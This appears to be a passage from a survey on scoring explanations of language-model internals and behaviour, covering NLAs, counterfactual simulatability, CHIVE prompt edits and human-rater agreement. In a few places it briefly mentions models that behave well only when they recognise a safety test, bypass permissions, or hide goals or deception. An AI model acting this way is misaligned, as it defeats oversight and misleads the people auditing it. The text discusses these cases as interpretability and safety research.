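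Šekrst and Geld accept these results but attribute them to the intervention, not to the reconstruction score. The edited words led to a different activation, and only the model's changed behavior gave evidence about what that activation does. This seems right, and they propose a practical test that follows from it. A researcher can edit a claim about purpose and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and check whether its behavior changes as the claim implies.

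### Are themes enough?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend NLAs as a source of hypotheses, which fits the earlier advice to read descriptions for themes and check them by other means. On this view, getting the dog's name wrong in the vet passage does little harm. If several descriptions mention an injured pet, a researcher still has a useful idea to test. In one real case, repeated mentions of Russian in descriptions of an English conversation helped the researchers find faulty training data.

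Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where it is least needed. Researchers can check a hypothesis about a rhyme by steering the model, but they may have no independent way to check whether a model has a hidden goal. They also worry that readers will not follow the advice, since Anthropic announced NLAs to the public as a method that "does speak for itself". They suggest printing claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its purpose, and marking the second kind as hypotheses until someone tests them. This would at least show readers which claims the reconstruction score could support.

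The defense also requires the themes to be right. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, measured this by asking separate questions about gist and detail. Their tool, AVPO, turns an activation into a guess at the original text. Another model then answers the questions from that guess alone, so a researcher can see whether a wrong answer came from the guess or from the model that read it. They compared AVPO with an activation oracle and two similar question-answering tools, LatentQA and UAV, but did not include NLAs in the main comparison.

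The first two columns of results come from six kinds of short text, and the last three from 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' medical notes. All the results use activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Tool | Gist score | Detail score | Main complaint correct | Name correct | Name invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 | 52% | 1% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 0.42 | 0.53 | 50% | 9% | 90% |
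| UAV | 0.45 | 0.53 | 46% | 8% | 87% |
| AVPO | 0.59 | 0.62 | 51% | 3% | 10% |

On the short texts, detail scores were slightly higher than gist scores, which seems to conflict with the other findings. The two kinds of question may not be equally hard, since a question about a detail can narrow down the possible answers. The texts were also at most 64 tokens long, so there was less information for an activation to lose. The medical summaries allow a clearer comparison because every tool was tested on the same two tasks, finding the complaint and finding the name. All four tools got the complaint right about half the time and almost never got the name right.

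AVPO's advantage is that it usually left the name out instead of inventing one. A test that counted only correct names would rank it below LatentQA and UAV, even though it is much less likely to mislead a reader. A score for details should therefore count omissions and inventions separately. Themes can be unreliable too, since for the complaint even the main subject of a one-sentence summary was wrong or missing in about half of the cases.

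### Training for true claims

If claim-level grades are better than reconstruction, it makes sense to train on them. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a judge that rewards claims it can verify as true and penalizes those it can verify as false. They used it only for the last 50 steps of training, after 500 steps without it. The share of accurate claims rose substantially and most other results held up, but the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activation.

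Their work also shows why such a correction is needed. During the first 100 steps of ordinary training, the descriptions improved on every test. After that, they became less useful for identifying the period in which a book was written, and less likely to mention a plausible method for a math problem that the model had solved internally. The reconstruction reward kept improving throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace information useful to a reader with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

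When they applied the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The vet example shows the incentive, since "the text mentions an animal" gets full marks for accuracy because it claims so little. A blind reader like the one Lek and colleagues used would expose the problem, because nobody could tell from that sentence that the animal was a dog, was hurt or was at the vet's.

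## Scoring explanations of a model's behavior

We can test an explanation of a model's behavior by using it to predict what the model will do when the input changes, then running the model and comparing. This is useful because the true cause of the behavior is usually unknown. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation supports such predictions. The test needs only prompts and outputs, so it works for explanations from any source, including the model itself.

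### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this test to free-form explanations. In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find there. The explanation sounded sensible but gave the reader a false idea of how the model would answer.

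For each explanation, the researchers had language models write six or ten related questions. A reader then inferred the model's answer to each one, or decided that the explanation did not settle it. A question is simulatable if the reader can infer an answer. The explanation gets two scores:

precision = simulatable questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer / all simulatable questions

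generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of simulatable questions

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and also answers questions about other birds correctly. We ask it about golden eagles, sea eagles, penguins and ostriches.

| Explanation | Simulatable questions | Correct predictions | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All birds can fly" | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | Higher |
| "Eagles can fly" | 2 | 2 | 1 | Lower |
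| "Birds can fly, except flightless ones such as penguins and ostriches" | 4 | 4 | 1 | Higher |

The first explanation is too broad, which lowers its precision. The second is too narrow, but its precision is perfect because the calculation excludes the questions it leaves open. An explanation can therefore achieve high precision by covering very little, and only its low generality reveals the problem. In the study's factual task, readers could infer an answer to about 59 percent of the changed questions, so the other 41 percent did not affect precision.

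Generality is a weak substitute for recall. It measures how much the covered questions differ from each other, not how much of the model's behavior they cover, so an explanation that applied to only a few very different questions would score well. The questions are also written to fit the explanation, so the test rarely includes the cases that a narrow explanation leaves out. Sentences generated from a unit's label have the same problem.

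Readers can disagree about what an explanation implies. One model answered that a monkey would not outlive a human, and its explanation compared their average lifespans. Some annotators thought this explanation showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others pointed out that it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues settled on a strict rule that counts a question only if the explanation, together with common sense, logically entails an answer.

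The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long out of date. On yes-or-no factual questions, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4. Precision was higher on a second task, where the models chose the better of two replies. Explanations written before the answer did no better overall than those written afterwards. As a check, the researchers made models justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83 to 38 percent, so the score can detect very bad explanations.

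Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make its behavior easier to predict. Precision was also unrelated to generality, so neither score can replace the other.

### From yes-or-no answers to longer text

A reader can predict a model's yes-or-no answer, but not the exact wording of its summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each explanation into small units, such as "include the key event". A changed input counts as simulatable only if it contains something matching every unit. Precision is the share of units that appear in the model's new output.

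Limpijankit and colleagues tried this on news summaries and medical advice. With human graders and GPT-4 Turbo as the model, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for advice. Generality was about 0.5 for summaries and 0.2 to 0.26 for advice. They suggest that models explain a skill, such as summarizing, better than a decision that depends on detailed knowledge. One added fact can completely change medical advice. For example, a model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but tell them to stop taking a caffeine supplement if they mention one.

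The comparison between the tasks is not entirely fair. The prompt for summaries included an instruction to keep the explanation abstract and a threat of a heavy penalty for specific details, which alone would raise generality. GPT-4 Turbo also split only 57 percent of explanations into units correctly in the medical task, compared with 96 percent for summaries. High precision for "include the key event" is also unimpressive, because anyone would expect a news summary to do that without reading an explanation.

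### How much the explanation adds

The same objection applies to the original study. The models got about 76 percent of the original factual questions right. If they did as well on the changed questions, a reader who knew the facts and ignored the explanations could have predicted about 76 percent of the answers, not far below the average precision of 80 percent.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the improvement over a reader who sees the model's original answer but no explanation. Their score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

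NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader is right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 85 percent with it, the NSG is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 percent. A negative score means the explanation makes predictions worse.

They tested 18 models on yes-or-no decisions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The changed inputs were other profiles from the same dataset, differing in at most two features. Using existing profiles avoids the odd or irrelevant questions that language models sometimes write. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as readers. Every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11 and 37 percent.

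The average hides some bad failures. For 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was too broad because it also covered the second case, where the model did the opposite. It also left out the pedestrians' gender, which apparently affected the choice.

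A positive gain does not show that the model has special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, and the drop was smaller for the other families. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could also supply.

The gain also depends on the reader and the changed inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several ways of editing factual questions, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds" or adding background facts. Explanations raised a weaker reader's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger reader's by about 15, so the same explanation can look twice as useful if a study chooses a weaker reader. On questions with added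 background facts, the stronger reader had less to gain because it was already right 63 percent of the time without an explanation, compared with 41 percent for the weaker one.

A capable reader may also ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, including one that guesses professions from biographies. They chose test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, language models given no explanation or examples scored above 0.7, which means they matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few predictions.

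Replacing class names with "Class_1" and "Class_2" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues wrote dummy explanations that only named the hidden class, such as "surgeon". These contained no information about how the classifier worked, but they beat every real method because readers learned from them what the anonymous labels meant. The researchers recommend including such a dummy in every anonymized test, using several readers, and oversampling the classifier's errors, where knowing the right answer doesn't help.

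### CHIVE: finding causes by editing prompts

Most of these studies use short, tidy tasks with obvious things to change. Karvonen and colleagues wanted explanations of odd behavior in real conversations, where the cause is not known in advance. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
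2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behavior and stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behavior now occurs.
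4. **Verify.** A separate judge rates how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

An investigation costs about $1 to $2 and produces a written explanation and a set of measured results. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the results as ground truth, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

They turn the results into claims that a given edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out claims with changes in between so that random variation doesn't determine the label. The false claims are plausible because each comes from an idea the investigator thought worth testing. They also filter out vague causes, results that don't repeat, and edits that change several things at once.

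### Three explanations of one coding error

The misread code mentioned at the start shows how such experiments can grade an explanation. The function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of error in 87 percent of its responses.

Three possible explanations are that Gemma is careless with code, that the names "max" and "min" mislead it, and that names suggesting a range mislead it. The table shows whether each would lead a reader to predict correctly whether the error remains common (occurs in more than half of the responses).

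| Edit | Error rate | "Careless with code" | "Misled by the names max and min" | "Misled by names that suggest a range" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Names changed to "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% | Right | Right | Right |
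| Correct predictions | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

"Careless with code" is too broad, because it implies errors on code that Gemma reads correctly. It has some basis, though, because closer attention helps somewhat. Prompting Gemma to look for bugs lowered the error rate to 43 percent.

The explanation "misled by the names max and min" is too narrow, because "upper" and "lower" often cause the same error. How much this lowers its score depends on the reader. Someone who takes it to mean "only those names" makes one wrong prediction. Someone who thinks it leaves open what happens with "upper" and "lower" makes three predictions, all correct, so the explanation gets a precision of 1.

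The third explanation does best, but it could be more exact. With the names "range" and "offset", the error rate was only 20 percent, even though "range" names a range. Changing just one of the original names also removed most of the error, leaving a rate of 17 percent with "a" and "min" and 7 percent with "max" and "offset". The trigger seems to be a pair of names that suggest an upper and a lower limit. Even from that wording, a reader could not predict that "upper" and "lower" would cause fewer errors than "max" and "min".

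Only the edit to "upper" and "lower" distinguishes the second explanation in the table from the third. CHIVE's evaluation would leave this edit out because the error rate fell by 30 points, which is between the two thresholds. The thresholds make the labels reliable, but they can also exclude the partial effects that show how far an explanation applies. Measuring these effects well takes more than 30 responses per prompt, because with 30 the true drop could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 50 points.

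### Do descriptions of activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools help a reader predict the results. The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a claim about an edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make five queries to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder with labeled features. These tools had already helped investigators find behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

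None of them improved the predictions. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, with two other models as readers for comparison.

| Reader's information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

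The result was the same for a second model under study, for different numbers of queries and without the quality filters. An automated overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't help either.

The readers did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The NLA's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma had registered this limitation, and Opus correctly concluded that asking for replies in natural language would not change the recommendation. In another case, Gemma filled in a missing channel name with "xqc", copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that the default setting did not matter. Without the tool, Opus had leaned slightly toward the right answer.

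The NLA made Opus more inclined to say that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The NLA's descriptions seem to lack the link between cause and effect. They stated it explicitly for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 percent). Checking every token of the conversation, not just those Opus had selected, raised this to only 1.2 percent. Weaker hints appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what a reader could learn from the conversation. In the randomNum case, a description can therefore be right about both the names and the error without helping anyone decide whether one caused the other.

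### What the result means for safety claims

The researchers do not conclude that the tools are useless. Anyone able to run the model could try the edit, so the test stands in for cases where no such check exists. It covers only behavior that a change to the prompt can switch on or off, and most of the examples are simple mistakes or odd choices. The tools were allowed only to read activations, because changing activations would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how well a perfect reader could do, and methods that examine a model's weights or circuits might perform differently.

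In a note in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of their announcement, one of the researchers writes that the test is fair but not the strongest case for interpretability. The example given is a model that avoids causing harm only because it has silently recognized a safety test. Checking this by editing the prompt would require a convincing scenario in which the model could do serious harm, which is very hard to build. Reading activations has a clearer advantage there.

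Another defense is that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used NLAs to find the cause of a behavior, and described each behavior to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. Both models listed the reported cause among their first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. Good hypotheses may be easy to get without the tools, at least for behavior that someone has already noticed, but choosing the right one is still difficult.

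The result matters for system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's system cards use these tools to support statements about what a model believed, for example that it regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission without that belief, which is a causal claim. A tool may also read the activations after the model has acted, so it may detect a representation of past deception rather than an intention to deceive.

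Most of these case studies also don't compare their results with those of someone who only read the transcript, so it is unclear how much the tool added. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive and testing them by intervention where possible. Their experiment supports this advice even if the tools work better on more sophisticated behavior, because no comparable test has yet shown that they do.

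### When the model explains itself

The same comparison with a transcript reader helps judge a model's self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their own behavior. Both improved greatly on new cases, but only to about the level of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. In a separate test, a Llama model trained on data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. So a high self-prediction score is not evidence that a model can observe its own workings.

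Written self-explanations were harder to score. The researchers gave them to five readers, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. After training, the explanations helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations made confident and often wrong claims about the effects of specific edits. If the researchers had used only weak readers, the training would have looked successful. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found gains, possibly because a decision about a short profile is easier to explain than a strange mistake in a long conversation.

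A language-model judge that graded the explanations directly was unreliable because explanations often came close to the relevant experiment without matching it. Untrained models also tended to write longer explanations with more guesses, which can inflate any score that checks only whether the true cause appears. In the randomNum case, an explanation might list the names, the surrounding code and a reluctance to point out bugs as causes. Such a score would give it full marks for including the names, although the experiments had ruled out the surrounding code and given little support to the reluctance.

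## Agreement between scores and human judges

In most of the tests so far, a language model stands in for a human reader. Researchers often justify this by reporting that their scores agree with people, but "human agreement" can refer to three different findings:

- **People agree with each other.** Two raters give the same answer about whether a passage fits the label "pet".
- **People agree with a score.** The labels or units that people judge to be good also get high scores.
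- **People can use the explanation.** Someone who reads the label correctly predicts where the unit fires.

None of these guarantees the others. Two raters could approve of "animal" as a label for the pet unit, and the label could get a high automatic score, but a person who relied on it would still wrongly expect the unit to fire on bears.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters read 100 passages and decide which ones fit the label "pet". Each marks ten, but the two sets have only five passages in common.

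| | Second rater: fits | Second rater: does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: fits | 5 | 5 |
| First rater: does not fit | 5 | 85 |

The raters give the same answer on 90 passages, which sounds impressive. But two people who each marked ten passages at random would agree on about 82, because they would both leave most passages unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieve:

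κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater had marked half of the passages and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. Raw agreement is therefore misleading for rare concepts, for the same reason that accuracy is. A related statistic, Fleiss's kappa, handles more than two raters.

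Kappa measures whether raters agree, not whether they are right. Two raters who agree on every item have a kappa of 1, even if both wrongly count every bear as a pet.

### Early comparisons

In 2023, Bills and colleagues compared their simulation scores with human preferences. People tended to prefer the explanation with the higher score, and did so more consistently when the gap was larger. This supports using the score to separate good explanations from bad ones, but it is weaker support for using it to choose between explanations such as "pet" and "animal", which often get nearly the same score.

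In the same year, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a manual rubric worth up to 14 points in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early study of SAE features. One researcher scored features and neurons without knowing which were which, giving points for confidence in the explanation, its fit with the unit's activity, its fit with the unit's effect on the output, and its specificity. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Giving points for specificity discourages vague labels, but it can also reward labels that are too narrow, such as "Labrador" for a feature that responds to pets in general. Because there was only one rater, we also can't tell how much the scores depend on that person's judgment.

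### Picking the odd one out

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* treats human judgments as the gold standard and accepts a model's judgments only if they correlate strongly with human ones. The paper's main test uses no explanation. A person or model sees five passages of 32 tokens and must find the one on which the feature does not fire. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. Those four have their active words marked, and the odd one has a similar number of random words marked.

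The researchers did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model, usually answering 10 to 20 questions per feature. They found the odd passage 64 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. On the examples with the strongest activity, they were right 78 percent of the time, so a study using only those examples would have made the features look easier to understand.

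Two people did the task separately for 40 features, and their accuracies had a correlation of 0.87. This figure is rough because each person answered only three to five questions per feature. Across all 105 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy, although people generally did better.

The paper also compares human accuracy with the two common explanation scores, fuzzing and detection. In the 2025 preprint, which covers 56 features, human accuracy correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. With 105 features, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.48. The gap between fuzzing and detection is unlikely to be due to chance. Inconsistent raters can't explain the low correlation for detection either, because if their reliability is 0.87, a perfect score could still reach a correlation of about √0.87, or 0.93.

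The marks on the words may explain the gap, because the human task and fuzzing both use them and detection does not. A third automatic test, which uses a small model to measure whether passages that activate a feature resemble each other, also suggests that the marks matter. In the preprint, the test's correlation with human accuracy was only 0.48 with an off-the-shelf model, and the researchers suspected that the model did not interpret the marks correctly. The correlation was 0.78 with another small model that they trained on marked passages.

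The marks can legitimately help, since they show which words activate the feature. But if four passages have marks on nouns and the fifth has them on "of" and "the", a reader can pick the fifth without understanding the feature. People and models could both use this cue, and their scores would then agree partly for the wrong reason. Chen found such cues in fuzzing tests, but nobody seems to have checked how much they matter here.

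A more basic limitation is that human accuracy in this task depends on the feature and not on its label. It would be the same whether the pet unit were labeled "pet", "animal" or "dog". A high correlation with fuzzing therefore shows that features with clear patterns tend to get high fuzzing scores, but not that fuzzing picks the right label for any one feature.

A unit with an accurate label can also score poorly on this task. Suppose a unit fires on pets and tax forms, and a rater sees three passages about pets, one about a tax form and one about the weather. The last two both look out of place, so the rater has to guess between them, although the label "pets or tax forms" would have shown that the weather passage doesn't belong.

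### Correcting for raters' mistakes

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the crowd-sourcing study mentioned earlier, had people judge neuron labels for image models. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a label with 15 pictures at a time and selected the pictures that fit the label. They did not have to guess whether the neuron fired. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the workers' judgments and the neuron's recorded activity, using pictures from the neuron's whole activity range.

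The workers had an estimated error rate of about 23 percent, which can ruin a score for a rare concept. If a label fits 50 of 50,000 pictures and one worker judges them all at that error rate, the worker would correctly mark about 38 pictures and wrongly mark about 11,500. A majority vote of three workers would still wrongly mark about 6,700.

The study corrects for this with Bayes' rule, which combines the workers' votes with a prior, meaning an estimate of how likely the label was to fit before anyone voted:

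P(fits | votes) = P(votes | fits) × P(fits) / [P(votes | fits) × P(fits) + P(votes | does not fit) × P(does not fit)]

One version of the method uses a prior of 5 percent for every picture. With three workers and an error rate of 23 percent, the formula gives the following results.

| Workers who say the label fits | Majority vote | Probability that it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | No | 0.1% |
| 1 of 3 | No | 1.5% |
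| 2 of 3 | Yes | 15% |
| 3 of 3 | Yes | 66% |

When most pictures do not fit the label, two yes votes out of three are weak evidence that a picture does, because they come more often from two mistakes than from a real match. The correction works best with the importance sampling described earlier. The researchers estimate that the two techniques together cut costs about 40-fold. The full study cost $2,160 and covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels, with 180 pictures per pair and three workers per picture.

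The correction assumes that workers err independently and equally often on every picture, but the study's agreement figures cast some doubt on this. In a trial with ten neurons, where ImageNet's labels supplied the right answers, the workers had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.395. If they had made random mistakes on 23 percent of the pictures, kappa could not have exceeded (1 − 2 × 0.23)², or about 0.29. The workers probably tended to misjudge the same pictures, or to err more in one direction. More votes do not remove a mistake that most workers share. The researchers also tried a correction with a different error rate for each picture, but it did slightly worse, perhaps because even nine votes per picture were too few to estimate the rates.

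Agreement was lower in the main study, with a kappa of 0.274 for neurons in one image model and 0.191 in the other. By comparison, three of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.774 on the ten trial neurons. Some of the workers' disagreement came from the labels. One labeling method sometimes produced the label "Undetermined Selectivity", and even a careful worker couldn't tell which pictures fit it. Low agreement can therefore be evidence against a label as well as against the raters.

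### When the human score is partly a model's score

The study's preferred version replaces the fixed prior of 5 percent with an estimate from SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture. If two of three workers say that a label fits, the probability that it does is 15 percent with the fixed prior but 77 percent with a SigLIP estimate of 50 percent.

The table shows the average correlation between neurons' activity and the corrected judgments for five labeling methods. DnD and MAIA use large language models to write labels. Linear Explanations normally gives each neuron a weighted list of concepts, but here it could use only one concept.

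| Labeling method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, fixed prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| INVERT | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| DnD | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests it did so because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activity. The methods based on language models concentrated on the strongest examples and often produced overly specific labels. A study that showed raters only those examples would probably have missed this fault.

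However, Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant only with the SigLIP prior. Linear Explanations also used a SigLIP model to choose its labels, so a label that SigLIP wrongly matches to a picture could benefit both when the method selects it and when SigLIP's estimate adjusts the workers' votes. Alternatively, the prior may have made a real difference easier to detect by reducing noise, since it made the estimates more accurate in the trial with known answers. But that trial used ordinary ImageNet classes, which SigLIP may recognize better than the concepts in hidden neurons. The results with the fixed prior are therefore better evidence of what the workers contributed.

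Human judges may not be worth paying for in a small study. Scoring with SigLIP alone had only about 15 percent more error than the combined human study. In the trial, it was about as accurate as a purely human evaluation with 800 judgments per neuron. The researchers recommend automatic scoring when the budget covers fewer than 100 human judgments per neuron, a combination of automatic and human scoring for 100 to 1,000, and human judges alone above that.

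### Can people use the explanation?

*SAEExplainer* tests this more directly. Three annotators each read explanations of 50 SAE features. For each one, they saw two texts with similar meanings, one that strongly activated the feature and one that did not activate it, and chose the text they thought more likely to activate it. They did not know which method had produced each explanation.

Guessing would give 25 right answers out of 50. The last column shows the improvement over guessing for each set of explanations, as a share of the maximum possible improvement. Kappa uses the same kind of correction for chance.

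| Source of the explanations | Average right answers out of 50 | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 31.00 | 24% |
| Activation oracles | 31.67 | 27% |
| GPT | 37.33 | 49% |
| Claude | 40.67 | 63% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 75% |

The default labels helped people very little once the wrong text resembled the right one. SAEExplainer's lead of almost 13 answers over these labels is probably real, but its lead of three answers over Claude could easily be due to chance with only 50 features. The paper reports averages but no agreement statistic, so it is unclear whether the annotators got the same features right.

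This design can expose a label that is too broad. If the label is "animal" and the texts are about a cat and a bear, both texts fit and the annotator has to guess. The design is less likely to expose a label that is too narrow. If the label for the same two texts is "dog", neither fits, but a sensible annotator may still pick the cat because cats and dogs are both pets, and the label's error then goes unnoticed.

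The choice of texts adds to this leniency. The right answer is always a strong example, so an explanation that leaves out weaker cases is not penalized. This matters especially for SAEExplainer, because its training rewards explanations for producing texts that activate the feature as strongly as possible. The paper acknowledges that this can narrow an explanation's meaning, but its human test cannot show how often that happened.

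### Which errors people miss

Raters miss many errors because the material they see doesn't reveal them. Even careful experts cannot tell that a label is too broad if they see only the unit's strongest examples, and they cannot find a mistake about the unit's effect on the output if they judge only inputs.

Raters can see the evidence of other errors but may lack the knowledge to recognize them. One of the clearest neurons in *Beyond Top Activations* seems to fire only on Alpine ibexes and mountain goats. A worker who cannot tell these animals apart would mark both as fitting the label "ibex", so the ratings would not show that the label is too narrow. The researchers warn that crowd workers may favor simple descriptions over ones that require expertise, and recommend expert raters for specialized subjects.

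People can also find an explanation plausible even though it predicts badly, as Chen and colleagues showed, or see patterns in random sentences, as the annotators in the BERT study did. Judges are more likely to make either mistake when asked "Does this explanation seem right?" than when asked whether one passage fits one label.

None of these studies had raters judge directly whether a label is too broad or too narrow. Parkhamchuk and Payne come closest, but they count the two faults together, so their inspection doesn't show which was more common. Simpler human studies are also scarce. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), who ran three large studies, note that few researchers have used people to compare neurons directly with the learned features of methods such as SAEs.

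Raters can judge whether individual passages fit the label, without being told where the unit fires. This is probably better than asking them directly about the label's breadth, which would require them to imagine passages they had not seen. The passages should include strong and weak firing examples, close negatives and random text. A researcher can then compare the answers with the unit's recorded activity and count false positives and false negatives separately. The crowd-sourced study collected such judgments but combined them into one correlation per label, which doesn't show whether the label is too broad or too narrow.

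### When agreement validates a score

People can agree perfectly with a score that has a serious fault. For example, in the earlier detection test of three labels for the pet unit, the scorer and the human raters might all apply the labels without mistakes. The table gives typical balanced accuracies for this case, both when the non-firing passages are random and when four out of five of them are about animals that are not pets.

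| Label | Scorer, random passages | People, random passages | People, close negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| "dog" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

On random passages, the correlation between the scorer and people is 1. A researcher might conclude that people have validated the score, although both the scorer and the people missed the fault in "animal". When the same people judge the same labels on close negatives instead, the correlation between their results and the scorer's results on random passages is 0.

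Human agreement is good evidence for a score when the raters see passages that could prove the score wrong. The comparison should also include several labels for the same unit, because a score can separate clear units from confusing ones but still fail to tell "pet" from "animal". Agreement among the raters also matters, since inconsistent answers would hide a real match between their judgments and the score. If a model helped produce the labels, the study should report the human results without that model's estimates.

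Human judges are the right authority on what a label covers, but not on when the unit fires. They can decide whether a sentence about a carthorse fits the label "pet", because the label is in their language and they are the ones who will read it. Whether the unit fires on that sentence has to be checked against its recorded activations, regardless of what the raters agree on.

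## Which errors matter most in a safety audit

An auditor uses explanations to choose which units to examine, to conclude that a danger is absent, or to state why a model did something. The harm an error does depends on which of these uses it affects.

### Three uses of an explanation

Nobody can read millions of labels, so an auditor may search them for words such as "deception" and examine only the units that match. A label that is too narrow can hide a unit from this search. For example, if a unit fires on false reassurances of every kind but its label is "airline apologies", the auditor has no reason to examine it. A label that is too broad does less harm if it still names the hazard, because the auditor looks at the unit's examples, sees the mistake and moves on. A label such as "formal writing" doesn't name the hazard, so it would hide the unit too.

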